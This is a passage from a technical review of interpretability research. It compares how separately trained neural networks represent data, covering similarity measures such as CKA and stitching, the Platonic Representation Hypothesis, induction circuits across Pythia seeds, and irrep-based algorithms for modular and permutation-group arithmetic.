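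$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the CKA is $(9 + 4)/(\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{24.25}) \approx 0.93$. The table also covers a second layer that is a quarter turn of the first, and one in which the dog and the ship have changed places.

| Second layer | Regression, variance explained | Procrustes, variance explained | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap, $k = 2$ |
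|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First coordinate × 1.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Dog and ship swapped | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A raw similarity score means little until we know what unrelated layers would score. The swapped layer's CKA of 0.5 is below the average of 0.67 that we get by assigning the four pictures to the four positions at random, so it isn't evidence of partial agreement. Of the 24 possible arrangements, eight are rotations or reflections of the original and score 1, and the other 16 score 0.5. The neighbour overlap also averages 0.67 over these arrangements.

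Researchers disagree about which differences a similarity measure should ignore. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the main dispute. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring all invertible linear maps, because the next linear layer could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for comparing networks in 2019, replied that if a layer has more coordinates than there are inputs, such a measure treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, for example, a linear regression can usually fit any target perfectly. They also pointed out that training is sensitive to stretching, and preferred measures that ignore only rotations, reflections and overall scale.

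Model stitching takes a different approach and tests whether one network can use another's hidden layer. We take the first layers of network $f$, add a small trainable map $h$ (usually linear plus a constant), and feed the result into the later layers of network $g$:

$$F = g_m\circ\cdots\circ g_{k+1}\circ h\circ f_k\circ\cdots\circ f_1$$

Training adjusts only $h$. If $F$ performs about as well as $g$, then $h$ has turned $f$'s layer into something that $g$'s later layers can use.

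Almudévar and Ortega (2026) explain in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a good stitch in one direction doesn't guarantee a good one in the other. For example, a sufficiently flexible map can always stitch a layer's input to its output by copying what the layer does, but if the layer discards information, no map can recover the input from the output. They therefore divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy in each direction and take the lower of the two ratios.

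### Early, middle and late layers

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a small convolutional image classifier that differed only in their initial weights. For a given layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the matching layer almost every time, while measures based on canonical correlation usually failed. So corresponding layers in these networks resemble each other, up to a rotation and some remaining error. The resemblance was stronger in wider networks.

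In image classifiers of this kind, agreement between networks is higher in early layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews stitching experiments by Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), which showed that the early layers of convolutional networks are more interchangeable than the later ones. The paper connects this finding to the filters for oriented edges that appear in the first layer of many image networks. Lenc and Vedaldi could also join a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to one trained on pictures of places, and the combined network still performed well.

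Bansal and colleagues returned to stitching in 2021 and found that networks trained without labels match networks trained with labels closely enough to be stitched together. Moschella and colleagues described each input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, which let them connect an English encoder to a French decoder without training a stitching map. Merullo and colleagues used a single linear map to connect a vision model to a language model, and the combined model could describe images and answer questions about them.

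The pattern across depth is different in GPT-2, where Roeder and colleagues found that the last hidden layer matched best across model sizes. So neither early nor late layers agree best in every kind of network. Shared inputs constrain the first layers, and the need to produce similar outputs constrains the last ones. Neither constraint applies directly to the middle layers.

There is less evidence on the middle layers of language models trained from different seeds. In the nine-seed comparison of Pythia-70m, matching features correlated only moderately even after the best rotation. Many of the larger comparisons between models can't establish how similar the middle layers are, because they score every pair of layers and report only the highest score. A high score then shows that some layer in one model resembles some layer in the other, but not how agreement changes with depth.

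### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learned from different kinds of data. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of an underlying reality. The hypothesis claims both that representations are becoming more alike and that this happens because they are approaching the structure of the world. Similarity scores can directly test only the first claim.

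Their first test compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each model did well on, then measured the neighbour overlap within each group. The most capable models had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

The second test compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Two models overlap more, and so organise the examples more similarly, when an image's nearest neighbours tend to have captions that are neighbours of its own caption. Huh and colleagues found that a language model's overlap with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well it predicted text. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, had a higher overlap than the other vision models, but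 its overlap fell after further training on image classification.

Duraphe, Smith and colleagues found a similar trend in astronomy. In *The Platonic Universe*, they used the same approach to compare models of galaxy images and spectra, and the neighbour overlap generally rose with model capacity.

The overlap between vision and language models was low in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured it at 0.135 for OpenLLaMA-3B and DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. With $k = 10$, an overlap of 0.135 means that the two models share an average of 1.35 of each example's ten nearest neighbours. The evidence for convergence is therefore mainly the upward trend, and the later disputes are about what causes it.

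### Scores that rise without any agreement

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width. Suppose two layers contain independent random numbers, with $n$ inputs and $d$ coordinates each. Their CKA should be close to 0, but chance correlations between coordinates raise it to about $d/(n + d)$. With 1,024 inputs, layers of 512 coordinates have a CKA of about 0.33, and layers of 8,192 coordinates have a CKA of about 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect on them is smaller, but it still grows with width. The expected neighbour overlap for unrelated layers is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width.

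Depth also inflates similarity scores if a study reports only the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, while two models with 10 layers each have 100, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairing between images and captions many times. Each time, they apply the same shuffle to all layers, recompute every score and keep the highest. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of these shuffled results, the calibrated score is

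$$\max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score. For example, an original score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if $c = 0.4$, and 0 if $c = 0.5$ or more.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between the similarity score and the ranking of the language models by capability.

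| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on their overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The correlation of 0.45 is weaker than before but isn't zero, and they present their results as little evidence for global convergence, not as proof against it. They found the same contrast when they compared language models with video models, although only the larger video models showed the trend in neighbour overlap.

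### Neighbours, distances and larger datasets

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on the size of their similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. It connects all the inputs in each layer with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point, and counts the links that the two trees share. This count ignores the lengths of the links, but the trees span the whole dataset.

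On the same 204 pairs, the tree overlap rose with model capacity even after calibration, and its ranking of the pairs had a correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour overlap's ranking. You and colleagues take this as evidence that convergence isn't only local. However, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour (if no two distances are equal), and these links make up at least half of the tree. We should therefore expect the two scores to correlate highly, and the tree gives little information about how distant clusters are arranged.

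Their result about distances is more informative. They gave each shared link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two layers, after putting both layers on a common scale. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement.

| $\tau$ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
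|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores must fall as $\tau$ shrinks, so You and colleagues also checked whether more capable models still scored higher. This trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. But the first row is consistent with lengths that typically differ by only 15 to 20%, and the strictest settings would penalise even tiny differences. The models seem to agree roughly on the distances between shared neighbours, and larger models don't seem to agree more closely.

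Another criticism is that, with only 1,024 examples, an input's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, so two models can agree simply because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car at the same angle, while a language model might match the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car.

Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million image-caption pairs. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k = 10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k = 1$. The overlap stayed stable when $k$ was set to 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so on this account the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is agreement about broad categories. The tendency of better language models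 to match vision models more closely also disappeared with $k = 10$ and a million pairs, but returned when $k$ was 1% of the collection.

Overlap stayed much higher for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. Among millions of examples, pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, had an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62. Using a larger collection therefore doesn't necessarily cause the collapse, and the criticism applies mainly to convergence between images and text, and less to similarity between the hidden layers of two language models.

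Koepke and colleagues compared models on ImageNet photographs using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two rankings. Two vision models from the same family scored about 0.95, and two from different families about 0.82. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models, even with detailed captions of several hundred words. The figure rose to 83 to 92% with CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions of greatest variation, so the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but differ in the details.

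They also tested 55 language models, including many released since the original study. The newer models no longer matched vision models more closely as their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks improved. The earlier trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction. These tests used a fixed set of vision models, so better ones might still raise the agreement.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a hidden layer's vectors depend on the input data as well as the model, so model capacity alone is unlikely to explain the similarity scores. It adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to be converging to. Barez and colleagues think there is weaker evidence for convergence in internal representations than for recurring algorithms, partly because of the results on calibration and sample size.

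### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Two layers can match closely as a whole even if few of their individual neurons do. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues paired up neurons in image classifiers trained from different seeds. Only some features appeared reliably in every network. Small groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace in two networks, although the neurons within the groups didn't match one to one.

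Later studies found that a minority of neurons have close counterparts in other networks. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in image models with different architectures, tasks and training data. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs across the models. The neurons they compared are in the MLP blocks, whose hidden layers can't be rotated freely, so a rotation can't explain why so few matched.

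A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also compare the features that sparse autoencoders find. This adds another source of disagreement, because the autoencoder is itself a network with a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

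The same problem appeared in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders that penalise the total activation were more stable than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

The language model was the same every time, so none of this disagreement comes from it. If autoencoders trained on two different models share 30% of their features, then, the models themselves may not differ in their features at all. To find out, we would need to check whether two autoencoders trained on the same model share more than that. We could also align the two models and apply a single autoencoder to both, as in the rotation tests on Pythia-70m.

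In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature found by one autoencoder has a similar counterpart in another, independently trained one. Stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features individually had little effect, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

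Many unstable features still reflect reproducible structure. Suppose part of a layer's activity spreads evenly over a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with features along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but the closest features have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so a strict comparison would count them as different. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in an artificial dataset with known structure. The autoencoders recovered the right subspaces but divided them into different features depending on the seed.

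### High scores and different uses

A similarity score compares the activations of two layers, but not how later layers use them. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the directions that affect the output. For example, let the inputs be the eight combinations of $p$, $q$ and $r$, where each is 1 or −1. One network has the hidden layer $(10p, q)$ and outputs $q$, and another has the hidden layer $(10p, r)$ and outputs $r$. The CKA of the two layers is 0.9999, but the networks' outputs differ on half of the inputs.

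Klabunde and colleagues give a more extreme example from output layers. Most similarity measures ignore the order of the coordinates, so two classifiers can get a perfect similarity score even if they give 100% probability to different classes for every input.

Stitching can also mislead in the opposite way, by succeeding between layers that have little in common. The two XOR networks have two-unit hidden layers with a CKA of only 0.04, and no function maps either layer to the other. But we can stitch Network A's layer into Network B with the linear map $(a, b)\to(a - 2b,\ 0)$, and Network B's layer into Network A with $(a, b)\to(a + b,\ 0)$. Both stitched networks solve XOR perfectly, because each map computes the answer from one network's layer and puts it in a form the other network can use. Nothing else about the layers has to match.

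Almudévar and Ortega's framework accounts for this. They call two layers functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about its answer. Layers that contain the same information about the whole input are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. But layers that are functionally similar for one task may contain different information about everything else. Stitching on a harder task, such as reconstructing the input, would show that the XOR layers differ.

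*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to consider how models use their representations in tasks.

Two networks with identical hidden layers and identical outputs could still use the layer differently. Suppose both have the hidden layer $(p, q)$, and $p$ equals $q$ on every input we test. One network could compute its output from $p$ and the other from $q$, and every measure in this section would still give a perfect score. To tell the networks apart, we would have to change $p$ in each while keeping $q$ fixed, and see which output changes.

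## Do the same circuits appear in separately trained models?

To show that two networks share a circuit, we have to show that components in one have counterparts in the other that read the same information, do the same thing with it and pass the result on in the same order. Matching activations aren't enough, because two networks may still use a layer differently when its activations match.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways two circuits can correspond. Their components can perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, form at the same point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum and the other four as additional evidence. Two attention heads having the same number within their layers doesn't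 count, because the numbering is arbitrary.

The idea that circuits recur across models, called universality, comes from research on image classifiers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in several convolutional networks. They suggested that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for those features in every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time. Showing that two networks share a circuit requires finding curve detectors in both and also finding the same earlier features feeding into those units in the same arrangement.

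### How an induction circuit works

The best-known candidate for a universal circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story contains the invented name "Zorby", which the model splits into the tokens "Zor" and "by". When "Zor" appears again later in the story, a model with an induction circuit can predict "by", even though it never saw the name in training.

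1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "by", it copies the identity of "Zor" into the residual stream, which now records both the current token and the previous one.
2. At the second "Zor", an induction head in a later layer looks for positions where the previous token was "Zor". The first "by" is such a position, so it receives most of the attention.
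3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it finds there, "by", to the current position. This raises the logit of "by" as the next token.

We can write the matching step as an equation if we ignore normalisation and position encoding. Let $e(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let $P$ be the product $W_OW_V$ of the previous-token head. After that head has acted, the stream at position $j$ is $e(t_j) + P\,e(t_{j-1})$. The part of the induction head's score that compares the current token $t_i$ with the token before position $j$ is

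$$W_Q\,e(t_i)\cdot W_K P\,e(t_{j-1}).$$

The circuit works if this score is large when $t_{j-1} = t_i$ and small otherwise. The score depends on $P$ only through the product $W_KP$, so two models can store the previous token along unrelated directions and still have the same circuit. The second head uses the first head's output, so the circuit requires at least two layers.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) call this an idealised description because several heads can share each job. In the two-layer model they study, two heads attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token and two are induction heads.

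A different circuit could make the same prediction. In a model that adds position information to the stream, a first-layer head at the second "Zor" could find the first "Zor" and copy its position. A second-layer head could then attend to the position after it, which would give that head the same attention pattern as an induction head. Researchers usually identify induction heads with a prefix score, which measures how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This score can't distinguish the two circuits, but disabling the previous-token head could, because only the first circuit depends on it.

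In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of various sizes, where they typically formed after about 2 to 5 billion tokens of training. Later work found that most Pythia models develop them soon after 2 billion tokens. Trott notes that the heads also tend to occupy similar relative depths.

### The same tasks at different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). The models had to do four simple tasks: work out who receives something in a sentence, choose a pronoun that matches a name, complete a later year in a range of dates, and make a verb agree with its subject.

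The first task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". To test a candidate circuit, Tigges and colleagues ran the model on this sentence but replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from a corrupted version of the sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is sufficient for that sentence. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance and used no more than 5% of the model's connections.

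Several types of attention head recurred across sizes:

| Type of head | What it does | When it emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated sequence | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the correct name from earlier in the sentence | After 2 to 8 billion tokens |
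| Copy suppression | Lowers the logit of an earlier token that the model already strongly predicts | Over the same range, but at varying speeds |

The heads identify indirect objects in three stages. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads then use this information to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". Finally, the name-mover heads copy "Mary", while the copy suppression heads reduce the logit of "John".

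Individual heads did not keep these functions throughout training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to perform more of it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

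To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each stage depended on the heads that were supposed to drive it. Their score was the effect of disabling those heads divided by the effect of disabling everything that could have influenced the stage. For example, if disabling the S-inhibition heads lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by 1.4, and disabling all earlier heads lowered it by 2, the score would be 70%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. They changed little during training and were also high in the larger models.

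So the algorithm and the main types of component were stable, but the individual heads, and sometimes their layers, varied. There were some exceptions to this stability. The 160M model's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy suppression heads help with this task in Pythia but hurt performance in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first described the circuit in 2022.

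Larger models also used circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Their circuits tended to change less during training, although the pronoun circuit sometimes changed substantially even late on.

The study follows one training run per size, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. The runs also used the same dataset, which may explain the similar timing. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful, which would make a given skill appear at a similar point in training at every size.

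### What changes with the seed

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made it possible to study seeds directly. They trained 45 new models, which together with the existing ones give ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at a given size differ only in the seed.

Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, measured by Cohen's $\kappa$, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so if two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Accuracy was much more consistent across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

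van der Wal and colleagues compared behaviour and how much linguistic information simple classifiers could extract from the hidden layers, not circuits. But they point out that step 1,000, when the models' answers stop being random, corresponds to about 2 billion tokens, close to the point where induction heads form. It also falls within the period when Fehlauer and colleagues found the seeds' predictions diverging. Models can therefore acquire the same type of component while their predictions are moving apart.

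Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes to study previous-token heads, the first component of the induction circuit. For a text of $n$ tokens, each head received the score

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it. A perfect previous-token head would score 1.

Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training. In nearly all of them, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around step 1,000. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations overstate how closely the curves agree, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate highly. Also, 12 of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so differences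 in later training would have little effect on the correlations.

The heads were less alike in position. In the 14M model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads were usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the strongest heads tended to be in the middle layers, but not consistently. Trott measured only attention patterns and didn't test whether the heads affected the models' predictions.

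Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split in heads that seem to help with ambiguous words. They gave models phrases such as "friendly lamb" and "marinated lamb", where the first word shows whether "lamb" means the animal or the meat, and measured how much each head attended from the noun to that word. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention rose most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

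In the main release of the 14M model, setting the query and key matrices of two such heads to zero damaged the model's ability to separate word meanings. Doing the same to two control heads in the same layer did less damage, and the difference was about a fifth of the intact model's performance. In Pythia-410M the effect was about 30 times smaller, perhaps because that model has 384 heads instead of 24 and their functions overlap.

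One of the two heads turned out to be mostly a previous-token head. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". The difference wasn't visible in the original phrases, where the informative word always came just before the noun. The comparison across seeds used the original phrases, and Rivière and Trott did not repeat the causal tests on the other seeds. The heads in layers 3 and 4 may therefore be the same previous-token heads that Trott found there, rather than a shared circuit for resolving ambiguity.

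### Finding the induction circuit without naming it

These studies began with a known function and looked for heads that performed it. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead grouped heads by how they responded to different kinds of text. The models were two-layer transformers with 3 million parameters, eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks, trained from four seeds.

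They sampled many small changes to a trained model's weights, favouring those that kept its loss low, and estimated a quantity called a susceptibility for each head and each token in its context. The susceptibility is negative if changes to the head that make the model worse overall also tend to make that token less likely, which suggests the head helps predict the token. It is positive if harmful changes to the head tend to make the token more likely, which suggests the head normally suppresses it.

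Baker and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find which heads responded together. The first component, a response common to all heads, accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. In the main model, these were the previous-token and current-token heads in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. The same separation appeared in all four seeds.

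Wang and colleagues examined the same four models and report that those trained from different seeds use different heads for induction, but that the types of head and how they group together are similar overall. This does not show that the circuits have the same connections, because heads that respond together in each model need not pass information to one another in the same way.

The method can also reveal unexpected structure. Wang and colleagues plotted tokens so that those with similar response patterns appeared close together. Space tokens that follow other spaces formed a separate fin, roughly ordered by the number of preceding spaces. This suggests that the model counts spaces, although the researchers don't yet know how. The same kinds of token tended to occupy the same parts of the plot in all four seeds.

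A follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), applied the approach to Pythia-14M and found clusters for hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular subjects. The clusters persist across model scales, which extends the evidence beyond the tiny model. They show that models respond to text in similar ways, but one would still have to trace the circuits behind those responses to know whether they are the same.

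### Where agreement is likely in advance

Some agreement between models follows from the way researchers search. Every model has a head that attends to the previous token more than the others do, so a search for the highest score always finds one. Trott found stronger peak attention in larger models, but part of the increase could come from taking the highest of 384 scores instead of the highest of 24, because more heads give more chances of a high score. A head's absolute score and a causal test are better evidence than its rank alone.

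A search for a known algorithm can also miss alternatives to it. Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in one trained model, then measured how well the same description fitted other checkpoints and model sizes. They included a head only if it passed a test for a function already on their list and disabling it hurt performance. A score of 50% shows that the known heads matter, but components outside the description may matter too. Different methods can also find different circuits in the same model, so some differences between two models' circuits may come from the method.

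The tasks may permit few solutions. In a transformer without MLP blocks, only attention moves information between tokens, so we could predict from behaviour alone that a model that continues a repeated name must have a head that retrieves information from earlier in the text. The particular two-step match is harder to predict, because the position-copying circuit would also work in some models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may show less agreement.

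The range of architectures is also narrow. Induction heads occur in transformers with and without MLP blocks, and Trott cites Zhang and colleagues' finding of analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. All of these models have attention heads. A state-space model carries a fixed-size summary of the text from token to token, so it could use the same induction algorithm as a transformer but would have to implement it without attention heads. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the open problems in mechanistic interpretability.

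Agreement between separately trained models would be more informative on a task that several known algorithms can solve, such as modular addition, because we could recognise a network that had learned a different algorithm.

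## What changes between seeds when the learned algorithm is known?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where four hours after ten is two o'clock. Small networks can learn it from examples, and researchers have worked out formulas for how some of those networks compute the answer.

### Adding by rotating

Suppose a network must output $c = a + b$ modulo a prime $p$. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this for $p = 113$. Choose a whole number $k$, the frequency, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The network's embeddings place each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Later steps add the two angles:

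$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

The final embedding is these two numbers multiplied by some scale $s$. The unembedding of each answer $c$ is $(\cos wc, \sin wc)$, so its logit is $s\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c = a+b$.

Any frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ gives the right answer on its own. For $p = 7$ there are three of them. If the right answer is 3, frequencies 1 and 2 give these logits, with $s = 1$:

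| Answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

Both frequencies give 3 the highest score, but they rank the wrong answers differently. Using both widens the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. With a large modulus, the gap for a single frequency is tiny, about 0.0015 for $p = 113$, so trained networks usually combine several key frequencies.

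### From numbers to permutations

Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of an algorithm for any finite group. A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements into a third, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 7 form a group under addition. The 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, in which combining two permutations means doing one after the other.

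An irrep gives each element $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ such that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$, and no change of coordinates splits all the matrices into smaller blocks. For addition modulo $p$, the irrep with frequency $k$ turns the number $t$ into a rotation by the angle $wt$. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, which is what the trigonometric formulas do. The general algorithm has three steps:

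1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each answer $c$, the output layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1}) = \rho(abc^{-1})$. This is the logit of $c$.

In suitable coordinates, the matrices only rotate and reflect. The trace of such a $d \times d$ matrix is at most $d$, and equals $d$ only for the identity matrix. If $c = ab$, then $abc^{-1}$ is the identity element, so the right answer gets the highest logit. For the rotations, the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, the same formula as before up to scale.

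$S_5$ has six irreps apart from the trivial one, which sends every element to 1. The sign irrep sends permutations made of an even number of swaps to 1 and the others to −1. The standard irrep uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. Its logit for $c$ is therefore the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer one swap away scores 2. The sign irrep alone isn't enough to determine the answer, because 60 permutations share the highest logit, but it rules out every answer one swap away.

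In one $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, the logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the traces of the standard irrep, 0.509 with those of the sign irrep and zero with those of the other irreps. Together the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the other 15% reduced the loss by 70%.

Of the network's 128 hidden neurons, 119 handled the standard irrep, 7 handled the sign irrep and 2 never activated. In the standard neurons, most of the variance depended on $a$ alone or $b$ alone. Only 11.3% came from the product $\rho(ab)$, but removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. A measure weighted by variance, such as CKA, would mostly compare the parts of this layer that aren't needed for the output.

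### What fifty seeds learned

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. They called an irrep "key" for a network if its traces contributed to that network's logits. On average, the key irreps explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and unembeddings for every group, and 84% to 96% of the variance in the MLP neurons. They concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm.

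The networks differed in which irreps they used. Across 50 seeds of the $S_5$ MLP, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often. Two five-dimensional irreps and the sign-standard irrep, whose matrices are the standard ones multiplied by the permutation's sign, appeared less often and at about equal rates. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, but some used more. They consistently learned the sign irrep first, but didn't learn the others in strict order of dimension. Transformers used fewer irreps than MLPs, although they had more parameters.

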